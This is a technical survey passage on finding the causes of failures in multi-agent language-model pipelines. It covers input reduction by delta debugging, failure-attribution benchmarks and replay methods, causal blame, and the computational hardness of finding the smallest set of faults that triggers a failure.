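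|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 22% | 16 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% | 78% | 80 |
| 9 | 2.0% | Below 0.01% | 92% | 144 |

The damage from a wrong test result depends on whether the test wrongly passes or wrongly fails, and on when it happens. If test 7 wrongly passes, the algorithm reaches the same answer another way, using two extra tests. If test 16 wrongly passes, sentence 5 stays in the final result. A false failure is worse. If test 8 wrongly fails, the algorithm permanently discards sentence 6, then searches sentences 3, 4, 7 and 8 for a failure that is no longer there and returns all four.

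Clapp, Bastani and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*, had the same problem with Android apps. They started from sequences of 500 random taps that reached a particular screen and looked for short sequences that still reached it. Because the apps behaved differently from run to run, they accepted a shorter sequence only if it worked in at least 18 of 20 runs. By their estimate, a sequence that passed had a better than 95 percent chance of working at least 85 percent of the time. After 20 such decisions, the simplest lower bound on that chance falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so they ran the final sequence another 20 times.

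The reduced sequences averaged fewer than five taps. Most also did well in the final check of 20 runs, though a few worked in only 11 or 12. Clapp and colleagues promise only approximate 1-minimality, because no fixed number of runs can distinguish a success rate of 90 percent from one just below it.

At 20 runs per test, reducing the sales note would take 320 runs. The auditor can avoid many of these by stopping a test after three passes, because 18 failures are then impossible. If inputs without the trigger never fail, the 12 passing tests take 36 runs. The four failing tests take at least 72, for a total of at least 108.

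Another way to save runs is to check deletions less often. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, reduced failing tests of a lift controller, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. Repeating every test was too slow in their simulators. Their faster method accepts deletions provisionally, saves the intermediate versions, and repeats runs only at some points. If the failure has disappeared, the method returns to an earlier version. Valle, Ali and Arrieta do not claim that the results are 1-minimal.

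The reduced tests often failed more reliably than the originals, which Valle and colleagues attribute to the removal of parts that added randomness. This makes a reduced case easier to debug, but its failure rate can overstate how often the original input fails.

### Variants that save tests

Repeating tests multiplies the runs wasted on unnecessary ones, so it helps to avoid as many of those as possible. Researchers have developed several variants of ddmin, each addressing a particular weakness.

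The algorithm doesn't use the structure of its input, so many of its deletions produce nonsense. The Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows this with the expression "1 + (2 * 3)" and a program that fails on any valid expression with brackets. All 20 attempted deletions produced invalid arithmetic, so the expression never got shorter. A reducer that uses the grammar can shorten the expression to "(3)" by replacing parts of it with smaller valid ones.

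Hierarchical delta debugging, by Misherghi and Su, uses structure in a similar way. It represents the input as a tree and applies ddmin to one level at a time, from the largest parts to the smallest. Zeller had taken a similar approach to the web page that crashed Mozilla, cutting it to one line in 57 tests before he removed single characters. In an agent pipeline, an auditor could first remove whole messages, then fields within messages, and then words. Someone normally has to adapt the reducer to each format, but *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) has a language model write the reducer.

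Another weakness is that ddmin treats all items as equal. A one-line request and a 5,000-word retrieved document would each count as one item, though the document is more likely to contain something necessary. In one compiler input, pieces from the same split ranged from 5 to 8,752 tokens. *WDD* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) splits the input by size instead of by number of items. On 62 test inputs, this made hierarchical delta debugging 51 percent faster and its results 9 percent smaller. With Perses, a tool that also uses grammar, it saved only 7 percent of the time and made the results 1 percent smaller.

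The basic algorithm also makes little use of earlier test results. ProbDD, a probabilistic variant, gives each item an estimated probability *p* of being necessary and tries to delete the group with the largest expected gain, which for *s* items is *s* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. If *p* is 0.25, a group of four is as good as any. If deleting that group removes the failure, the estimate for each of its items rises to *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*), here 0.37, and the best group size falls to two. After another unsuccessful attempt, the estimate rises to 0.61, and the algorithm tries items one at a time.

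*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that ProbDD needed 52 percent fewer tests and 27 percent less time than ddmin on 76 inputs, with no significant difference in the size of the results. ProbDD's probabilities rise by a factor of about 1.58 in every round, so they mostly reflect how many rounds an item has survived. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with plain counters, the algorithm performed just as well.

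Fewer tests are needed because two kinds that seldom reproduce the failure are skipped: those that keep only one small piece, and those that retry deleting something an earlier test showed to be necessary. In the reduction of the sales note, 8 of the 16 tests kept only one or two sentences from a single piece, and none of them reproduced the failure.

ProbDD gives up the guarantee of 1-minimality, because once it has tried deleting an item alone and found it necessary, it never tries that item again. Suppose it deletes sentence 8, the correction to the delivery date, while the impossible date is still in the note. The pipeline stops to ask a question instead of failing, so ProbDD marks the correction as necessary. It later deletes the impossible date successfully, but the correction stays even though it is no longer necessary.

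Tao and Xue's method records how often an input has behaved monotonically so far. The more often it has, the more readily the method skips any subset of an input that has already passed the test. It took 22 percent less time than ProbDD and produced results 3 percent smaller.

All of these gains come from conventional software, with inputs such as C programs that crash compilers and XML files that trigger bugs in XML processors. A pipeline of agents costs far more per run, so running fewer tests would save more money. But its behaviour is also less monotone, so the skipped tests may be ones the reduction needed.

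### A contract checker at Amazon

In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) used delta debugging on a system under development at Amazon Web Services. The system compares signed contracts with the configuration files where staff entered the terms. It kept reporting that account numbers differed when they were the same.

The input had 502 paragraphs of instructions, contract text and data. The researchers put each one inside a semantic marker, a short code computed from the text, and told the model to cite the markers of those it used in its reasoning. The model cited 21, which the researchers then reduced with a version of ddmin adapted from the method of Clapp and colleagues. This version counts a test as a failure only if more than a set number of repeated runs fail. After 28 runs, three paragraphs remained: an instruction, a line from the contract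 and the matching data.

The instruction was that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match". The number had hyphens in one document but not in the other, so the model reported a difference. The developers changed the instruction and added examples, and the error disappeared. When Zhu and colleagues gave an AI coding tool the three passages, the wrong output and the full input, it found the same problem and fixed it by changing 36 of 29,516 tokens.

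Most of the reduction, from 502 passages to 21, came from the model's own citations, so the method depends on those citations including the cause. Zhu and colleagues tested this with questions about invented families on 11 models. Given only the cited passages, every model answered correctly every time. With the cited passages removed, ten models were right at most 5 percent of the time. The other, which could sometimes find a longer route through the family tree, was right 23 percent of the time.

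That is good evidence for questions whose answers follow from a few stated facts, but weaker evidence for influences that a model doesn't mention. In the chains that Hsu and colleagues studied, social media comments shifted the agents' judgements even when the written reasons did not repeat them. In the tests, the researchers also began the model's answer with some of the cited passages and let it finish, instead of just deleting passages and starting again. This shows where a line of reasoning leads more directly than it shows what a shorter input would do.

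In a further test, they planted false relationships in a family description of 42 passages. The model cited 13 passages in reaching a wrong answer, and the algorithm reduced these to a 1-minimal set of seven that included the planted errors.

For failures that came and went, they used a score instead of deletion:

score = share of failing runs that cite the passage − share of passing runs that cite it

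A passage cited in three of four failing runs but only one of six passing runs scores 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58. The contract checker sometimes reported the wrong spending commitments, and the high-scoring passages showed that the instructions had no rule for which figure to use when an amendment changed the main contract. After the coding tool added a sentence giving priority to amendments, all ten repeat runs were correct.

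The researchers had no answer key for that case, so they treated the most common answer in ten runs as correct. This works only if the system is usually right. If the manufacturer's pipeline scheduled 105 units in eight runs out of ten, the same rule would label the two good runs as failures.

### Using a reduced case

A reduced case is most clearly useful for diagnosis. An engineer who sees only sentences 3 and 6 knows to investigate the number reader and the rule that lets an approval override a check, although the reduced case does not determine which to repair. The Fuzzing Book points out that reduction also makes duplicates easier to recognise. If ten long notes all shrink to a dot and an approval, their failures probably have the same cause.

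A reduced case is also a good regression test because it is short and runs quickly. Zeller and Hildebrandt recommended making reduction a standard part of automated testing. But the auditor should also keep the original input, because a repair can be too narrow. An instruction to read "105.000" as 105,000 would pass the reduced test but would not fix "98.000". *SEDCoT* (2026), a system that uses language models to translate old COBOL programs, guards against this by attempting repairs with the full failing input first and reducing it only for the last attempt.

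The original input may contain other triggers besides the one in the reduced case. The web page that crashed Mozilla had several selection menus, and the algorithm returned one of them. Zeller advises repairing the fault, running the original input again and, if it still fails, reducing it again.

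## Tracing a failed run back to the error that decided it

Reducing an input shows which parts of it are necessary for a failure, but not which agent went wrong or when. Sometimes an auditor has only the trace of one failed run and nothing to reduce. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". It works backwards from a failure, unlike fault injection, which starts from a run that passes.

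Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents to suit the question. These runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average about 52 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, assigning each one responsible agent and one step.

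### The decisive error

The labelled step is meant to be the decisive error. Let *Z* = 1 if a run fails and *Z* = 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the recorded run, and let τ(*i*, *t*) be the run that results when a correct action replaces the mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the decisive error is the earliest of them.

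The manufacturer's original run has four steps: the forecast, the schedule, the transport booking and the approval. Correcting the forecast makes the run succeed. Changing only the schedule to 105,000 creates a mismatch with the forecast, so the checking agent stops the run. If the auditor counts a safe stop as a success, changing any of the four steps prevents the failure, and the auditor needs the rule about the earliest step to single out the forecasting agent. The salesperson's note can't be the deciding error because the definition covers only what agents do.

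Which mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. The Who&When definition adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that makes the earliest mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one, because no mistakes remain after it. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition but lets the agents continue from the corrected step, so they can still make other mistakes. The analysis below uses this version, which an auditor can test by replay.

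In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first failure from which the run never recovers. They relabelled 44 of the Magentic-One runs and chose the same step as Who&When in only 16. In one run, the orchestrator switched to another agent and recovered from the error labelled in Who&When, but an invented file path later ended the run.

### Reading the log

The method that takes the least work is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent made the deciding error and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried this in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The third way resembles a binary search, but one wrong choice early on permanently rules out the right answer.

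Small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy a lot. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6 to 24 percent by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' guidelines.

Errors are harder to trace in long logs because the relevant steps lie far apart among repeated text. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows handoffs and recurring details, such as an unusual number, back to earlier steps. It then gives the model those steps in detail and the rest of the run in outline. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this raised step accuracy on Who&When from 37.0 percent with the full log to 44.6 percent. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a filter, DuoTrace, on successful runs. The filter keeps the 20 percent of steps that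 look least normal, along with their neighbours, and raised step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six log-reading methods.

### Comparing repeated runs

Words in a log that only suggest a failure can also mislead a model reading it. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a Magentic-One run in which the system had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. The system searched the web with a poor description of the paper at steps 3 and 21. A model reading the log attributed the failure to a step in between, where a file tool had returned "Error" and "file not found".

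Their method, FAMAS, repeats the whole task and looks for actions that recur when it fails. In four further runs of the fish-bag task, the failed runs tended to repeat the poor search, while the successful ones used a better one. The idea comes from software testing, where a common score for how suspicious an action looks is

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

where *F* is the number of failed runs, *f* the number of failed runs that contain the action, and *p* the number of passing runs that contain it. FAMAS adds factors for how often each agent acts, so that a rarely used agent isn't overlooked.

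Suppose the manufacturer's pipeline fails in 6 of 10 runs. The forecasting agent reports 105 in those six runs and no others, so this action scores 6 / √(6 × 6) = 1. The checking agent approves the plans in all ten runs, so its approval scores 6 / √(6 × 10) = 0.77. But the production agent schedules 105 units in the same six runs only, so its action also scores 1, and the score alone can't separate an error from its consequences. The score also can't single out the error if every run fails, because every action that occurs in all of them then scores 1.

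### Replaying with a correction

Replay comes closest to the definition because it tests the effect of changing the suspected step. In AgenTracer, a model called the analyser is given the failed run, any error messages and the right answer to the task. It proposes a small correction to each step in turn, starting with the first, and the agents continue from the corrected step. The search stops at the first correction that leads to success. An average Magentic-One run could need about 52 replays, even if none is repeated. The analyser must not reveal the full solution, because putting the answer into an early step could make the run succeed even if that step didn't cause the failure, and the search would wrongly identify it as the decisive error.

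DoVer needs fewer replays because a model first guesses where the mistake is. DoVer divides the run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and makes one guess per attempt. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or message at the suspected point and lets the run continue. This turned 18 percent of failures into successes on one set of web tasks and 28 percent on a set of general questions. It confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 percent of the guesses. Some of the other guesses may have been right, because a clearer instruction doesn't help an agent that lacks the necessary skill.

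A corrected run can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore compares each correction with a placebo, which replays the agent's original action from the same point. If the manufacturer's run succeeds in 4 of 5 continuations with the corrected forecast and in 1 of 5 with the original one, the correction is credited with raising the success rate by 60 percentage points.

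They used this score to test 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop, letting each model replace one action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but there were 5 failures that no model could repair. Any repair that works counts toward the score, so the score doesn't prove that the model found where the failure began.

The comparison also requires the replay to restore the earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure and report whether it does, and say that DoVer and several similar methods do not. Canale and Soulis check that every recorded tool result recurs exactly, but their shop is deterministic. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, object that changing one step alters later prompts and tool results, so replays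 may identify different culprits. They instead have several models review a judge's answer, which avoids this instability but leaves the answer untested.

### Modelling how the error spread

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reconstruct the path of the error before they choose a culprit. Their method, EMFA, would handle the manufacturer's run as follows:

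1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, here the approval of plans for 105 units.
2. Record which steps used information from which others, and follow these links back from the approval through the two plans to the forecast.
3. Go forward again and mark where the error entered, where agents passed it on and where anyone corrected it. The figure 105 enters with the forecast and is never corrected.
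4. Look separately for loops, in which agents keep trying to do the same thing without progress.
5. Choose up to two suspects from the path and two from the loops, and ask a model which repair would have saved the run.

Removing either search lowered step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs, from 50.0 percent to 33.3 percent without the search for loops and to 13.5 percent without the search along the path. The last stage relies on a model's judgment and doesn't replay the run. EMFA can therefore explain how an error might have spread, but the auditor still has to test whether correcting it helps.

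### How accurate the methods are

These are the results on all 184 runs of Who&When, newest first:

| Method | Published | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLFA, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| EMFA, with GPT-4o | October 2026 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| DuoTrace, added to a log reader called CORRECT | August 2026 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| FAMAS | September 2025 | 57.6% | 29.3% |
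| Best original log-reading results | May 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |

The figures for EMFA combine its separate results for the two kinds of run. There has been clear progress since 2025, but the order of the top three is uncertain because the test conditions and underlying models differ. Luo and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each task, Liao and colleagues did not, and the original results average both conditions.

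Liao and colleagues also copied some rival results from earlier papers. They list CHIEF, an earlier method, with a step accuracy of 29.3 percent on the Magentic-One runs and 45.6 percent on the others. When Luo and colleagues ran CHIEF with two smaller models, it reached only 10 to 14 percent and 37 to 41 percent, respectively, even with the right answers supplied. The comparisons that Liao and colleagues ran themselves are fairer because every method ran under the same conditions. In those comparisons, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the next best method by 2.2 points, which is four runs.

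Accuracy also depends on the length of the run. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *CatchBench* (2026), the best method found the labelled step in 45.2 percent of the short, algorithm-generated runs, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing. On LongRCA, a newer benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, CoLFA found the exact step in 22 to 24 percent of cases.

Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In 7 of those 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step, and in 9, the agents had attempted the task several times, with possible mistakes in each attempt. GPT-5 agreed with 53 percent of the clear labels but only 7 percent of the uncertain ones. Some labels also hold an agent responsible for a final answer that the harness had produced.

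Other benchmarks have a different weakness, because a step's position can reveal the label. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the sets they tested. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in the ALFAgent set, where the researchers had inserted the errors and no written reasoning followed them, choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7 percent of the time.

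A method that finds the right step about half the time can still save an auditor a lot of reading, but its answer is only a suggestion of which step to replay first.

### When no single step decides the failure

Some failed runs have no wrong step to find. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures of customer-service agents and looked in each for an action that made the goal unreachable. Replay confirmed such an action in only 66 of them (11.1 percent). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task.

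Under this definition, a run with two errors may have no decisive error, depending on how the errors combine. For example, if the forecasting agent misreads the note and the logistics agent misreads the delivery calendar, correcting only one error doesn't save the run. Philosophers call such a failure overdetermined.

In another run, the checking agent is told to compare every forecast with last year's sales but skips the comparison. This failure requires both the misreading and the skipped check, so correcting either one prevents it. The definition selects the misreading because it came first. Fixing the check may be more useful, since a reliable check would also catch forecasts that are wrong for other reasons.

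Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of causation that covers both cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of events caused a failure if three conditions hold:

- The events and the failure both happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the failure, possibly while some other events stay as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

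In the overdetermined run, the misread number and the misread calendar together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Earlier versions of the account counted each as a cause by itself. If a run fails only when both errors occur, each error is a cause by itself.

Keeping other events as they were matters when a pipeline has a backup. Suppose the first forecasting agent should have responded to the note by reporting that the number was unclear, but that report would have activated a second forecasting agent, which would have misread the note too. Correcting the first agent would not prevent the failure, though its misreading clearly led to the original one. Halpern's version still counts the first agent's misreading as a cause, because the backup did not act in the real run and can stay inactive in the comparison. An auditor can do the same by switching off the backup during the replay.

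Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the blame among the errors. Let *v*(*S*) = 1 if the run fails when only the errors in *S* remain, and 0 if it succeeds. The auditor adds the errors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each error the average change in *v* it causes. In the overdetermined run, whichever error is added first causes the failure, so each gets a share of ½. When the failure needs both errors, whichever is added second causes it, so each again gets ½.

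The shares are therefore identical, although one run needs two repairs and the other needs only one. For two errors *a* and *b*, the auditor can tell the cases apart with the interaction

*v*({*a*, *b*}) − *v*({*a*}) − *v*({*b*}) + *v*(∅)

which is −1 if either error is enough and +1 if the failure needs both.

| | Either error is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one error | Still fails | Succeeds |
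| Decisive error | None | The earlier one |
| Halpern's 2015 version | The pair is the cause | Each is a cause |
| Shapley shares | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Researchers have begun to use Shapley values in work on agents. Canale and Soulis describe Causal Agent Replay, a method that uses them for steps that interact, though its developer has validated it only on synthetic models.

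### How far errors travel in long runs

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs suggests that such cases are common. In 26 runs, the model they used for annotation found a second, independent fault that also reached the failure. In another 8, the second event was a fault in the harness. The records do not show whether each fault would have caused the failure on its own, so the number of these runs with no decisive error is unknown. Who&When nevertheless gives every run exactly one label.

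The study's annotator also recorded a median of five hops between an error's origin and its visible symptom, where a hop is a step that reused the wrong information. Typically, an error began as a wrong belief in one agent's plan or notes, reached another agent in a message, and then led to an action.

The origin was earlier than the Who&When label in 37 of the 88 runs that had one, by a median of three steps. Usually the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. By the formal definition, the earlier step should often have been labelled the decisive error, unless the agents would have made the same mistake again. In 11 runs the origin was later than the label, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and something else caused the failure.

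Finding the origin of a failure doesn't always make it easy to repair. The annotator judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

A method that returns a single error can therefore identify a real one whose correction does not fix the run. An auditor should replay the run with the suspected step corrected and, if it still fails, keep that correction and search again. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) allows for several causes from the start. Its method begins with a user's complaint, traces it to earlier steps, and proposes up to four repairs, each of which may change more than one step. A model judges whether each repair would be sufficient and whether it changes as little as possible,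 but the method does not replay the run. Benchmarks are also beginning to allow for more than one answer. According to *DeFA* (2026), some runs in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, have several acceptable answers.

### From a decisive error to a trigger

An error is decisive if removing it from a particular failed run makes that run succeed, and it is a trigger if adding it to runs that would otherwise pass raises the failure rate by at least the chosen threshold. An error that decided one run is therefore not necessarily a trigger in general.

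Suppose the misread forecast was decisive in a run where the checking agent skipped its comparison with last year's sales. The auditor puts the misread figure, 105, into 20 runs that would otherwise pass. The checking agent makes the comparison in 17 of them and stops the run, so 3 fail. The misreading raises the failure rate by 15 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 20, so the trigger is the misreading together with the skipped check.

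Engineers usually also want to know what made the agent commit the decisive error. The trace may show that the forecasting agent misread the number, but the dot in the note caused the misreading, and engineers can include that dot in a test.

Who&When Pro partly closes the gap between the two ideas. According to *ReCast* (2026), the developers of Who&When Pro inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. Each error in those runs was enough to make one run fail once. To find out whether an error regularly causes failure, an auditor has to inject it into many passing runs, with different notes and several repeats of each.

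## Why the smallest trigger is hard to compute

Fault injection, reduction and tracing can all find a trigger, but none of them guarantees the smallest one. Part of the difficulty is that auditors learn how agents behave only by running them. Suppose instead that the agents always respond to the same messages in the same way, and that the auditor has a complete description of their responses. The auditor can then calculate the result of any set of faults without running the pipeline.

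Finding the smallest trigger could still take far too long because there are so many sets of faults to consider. Fifty possible faults make 2⁵⁰ sets, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer checking a million sets per second would need almost 36 years to test them all.

### What NP-hard means

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every subset of *n* faults is not efficient, because each additional fault doubles the number of subsets.

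NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. "Does this pipeline have a trigger of at most three faults?" is in NP, because an auditor given a proposed set of faults can calculate their effects. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. They write this belief as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve.

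An auditor might settle for a trigger that is nearly the smallest. An approximation algorithm has a ratio of *r* if the trigger it returns is never more than *r* times as large as the smallest one. The ratio matters for safety claims because it limits how small an undiscovered trigger can be. If an algorithm with a ratio of 2 returns a trigger of six faults, every trigger has at least three faults.

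### Six checkers and three sources

Suppose the manufacturer adds a final agent that sends orders to suppliers, but only after six checking agents have approved them. A wrong order goes out only if all six checkers have false information. The checkers rely on three sources, and the auditor knows which checkers each source would mislead if someone corrupted it:

| Corrupted source | Checkers it misleads |
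|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The smallest trigger is corrupting A and B. A natural way to search for it is the greedy method, which at each step corrupts the source that misleads the most additional checkers. It starts with C, which misleads four. Only checkers 3 and 6 have yet to be misled, and no single source misleads both, so the method adds A and then B. It ends with three sources instead of two.

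This is an example of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. An auditor can turn any set cover problem into a pipeline like this one, with a checker for each item and a source for each set. A group of sources then misleads every checker exactly when the matching sets contain every item. An efficient algorithm for finding smallest triggers would therefore solve set cover efficiently, and set cover is NP-hard.

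This kind of argument, called a reduction, proves that some pipelines are as hard to analyse as set cover, but not that all are. The hard pipelines can be simple, with no loops, memory or randomness.

In the example with six checkers, the auditor could improve the greedy result by trying to remove each source, because A and B still cause the failure without C, but this doesn't always help. Suppose there are 14 checkers, and A misleads the first seven while B misleads the other seven. C misleads four checkers from each half, D misleads two others from each half, and E misleads the last one in each half. The greedy method chooses C first, because it misleads eight checkers and A and B mislead only seven each. It then chooses D and E, because each misleads more of the remaining checkers than A or B does. The set {C, D, E} is 1-minimal, so the auditor can't shrink it by removing one source, but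 {A, B} is smaller and also misleads all 14 checkers. If the same pattern continues to 2,046 checkers, the greedy method chooses ten sources when two are enough.

For *n* checkers, the greedy method selects at most 1 + ln *n* times the smallest number of sources, where ln is the natural logarithm. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do much better, because none can guarantee a ratio of (1 − ε) ln *n* for any fixed ε above zero.

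With 100 checkers, the greedy method finds a trigger at most 5.6 times as large as the smallest one. If it finds a trigger of 12 sources, the smallest must have at least 12 / 5.6, or about 2.1, sources. The auditor can therefore rule out a trigger of one or two sources, but the smallest could still have anywhere from three to 12.

### Faults that spread through a network

The checkers in that example don't influence each other. In networks where they do, the corresponding problem is target set selection. Each agent has a threshold, and it becomes faulty once at least that many of its neighbours are faulty. The task is to find the smallest set of agents whose initial faults eventually make all the others faulty. Much of the research is about marketing, where a company chooses which customers to give free samples, but Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Inapproximability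 of Target Set Selection and Generalizations*, also mention faults in distributed computer networks.

The size of the smallest trigger depends heavily on the agents' thresholds. In a ring of six agents, one faulty agent is enough to bring down the whole ring if every threshold is one, but it takes three if every threshold is two.

Ning Chen proved in 2009 that target set selection is even harder to approximate than set cover. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm for networks of *n* agents can guarantee a ratio of

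2^((log *n*)^(1 − ε))

for any fixed ε above zero. This expression eventually exceeds every power of log *n*, though it grows more slowly than √*n*. Feige and Kogan (2019), in *Target Set Selection for Conservative Populations*, showed that P ≠ NP is a sufficient assumption, even if every agent has exactly three neighbours and a threshold of one or two. The best guarantee they knew of was a ratio of about *n* / log *n*, which is little better than making every agent faulty.

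The problem is easier if every agent becomes faulty only when more than half of its neighbours are faulty. An efficient algorithm can then find a trigger that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

#### When the smallest trigger is small

If the smallest trigger contains *k* of a network's *n* agents, trying every set of *k* agents takes about *n*^*k* steps. With 100 agents, there are 161,700 sets of three but 1.19 billion sets of six. A better algorithm might take *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c* steps, where *f* is some function and the exponent *c* does not depend on *k*. Such an algorithm could handle large networks when the smallest trigger is small.

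Bazgan and colleagues proved that even a poor approximation is probably impossible in that time. For any computable functions *f* and ρ, no algorithm that takes *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c* steps can guarantee a ratio of ρ(*k*), unless FPT = W[P]. FPT is the class of problems that can be solved exactly in this kind of running time, and most researchers believe W[P] is larger.

Their proof starts from circuits made of AND gates and OR gates, which have the same logic as fault trees. Finding the fewest inputs that turn on such a circuit is the same as finding the smallest cut set. Dániel Marx had already shown that this problem has no such approximation unless FPT = W[P]. Bazgan and colleagues convert a circuit with *n* inputs into a network of agents:

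1. Replace each AND gate with an agent whose threshold equals its number of inputs, and each OR gate with an agent whose threshold is one.
2. Replace each connection with a small group of agents that lets faults spread in only one direction.
3. Make *n* + 1 copies of the gates, all of which read the same *n* inputs.
4. Connect the output of every copy back to every input, and set each input's threshold to *n* + 1.

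If a set of inputs turns on the circuit, the same inputs make every output agent faulty. The outputs then make the remaining inputs faulty, and the fault reaches all the other agents. Conversely, if fewer than *n* agents are faulty at the start, at least one copy of the gates contains none of them. If that copy's output becomes faulty, the inputs must have caused it, so those inputs also turn on the circuit. The smallest sets for the circuit and the network therefore have the same size.

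The problem is hard even without loops, because Marx's result applies to the circuits themselves. A fault tree has no loops, but its smallest cut set is just as hard to approximate if its branches can share events and gates.

#### Trees and networks that resemble them

Target set selection is easy if the network is a tree, meaning that it has no cycles. Each connection in a tree joins two parts that can influence each other only through that connection. An algorithm can therefore start with the agents at the ends of the branches and work inwards, calculating for each branch only how many faulty agents are necessary with and without help from the rest of the tree. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (Chiang, Huang and colleagues, 2011) reports that Chen found an efficient algorithm for trees in the same work that established the limit for general networks.

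Chiang and colleagues solved the problem in linear time for a larger family of networks, those made of rings and fully connected groups joined at single agents. They also describe an earlier algorithm that takes *n*^O(*w*) steps, where *w* is the treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree (a tree has a treewidth of one).

An orchestrator with several specialised agents forms a star, which is a tree. If all the agents also share a memory, the auditor can treat the memory as another agent. This adds many cycles but raises the treewidth only to two. Many real pipelines may therefore be much easier to analyse than the general results suggest, as long as thresholds describe their agents reasonably well.

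The answer for a star also depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose an orchestrator works with nine specialised agents. Each of the nine accepts a false claim after hearing it once, but the orchestrator accepts it only after hearing it from ten sources. If the auditor counts agents made faulty, the smallest trigger is the orchestrator alone. *Whom to befriend to influence people* (Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues, 2016) covers a variant in which an outsider has to persuade the agents with messages and can send only one to each. The smallest trigger is then ten messages, because the orchestrator needs to hear the claim from the outsider and all nine agents. This variant is also easy to solve for trees, and Chen's limit applies to it in general networks.

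#### Agents that fail only after all their neighbours

Suppose every agent becomes faulty only after all its neighbours have. If two connected agents both start out working, neither can become faulty, because each can do so only after the other. For the fault to reach every agent, the initially faulty agents must therefore include at least one agent from every connected pair. Such a set is called a vertex cover.

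Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, but a simple method finds one that is at most twice the minimum size. The auditor starts with an empty set, picks any connection with neither end in the set, adds both ends, and repeats until no such connection is left. The bound holds because the picked pairs share no agents and every vertex cover needs at least one agent from each pair. In the ring of six agents with a threshold of two, the method can pick three separate pairs and include all six agents, although three are enough.

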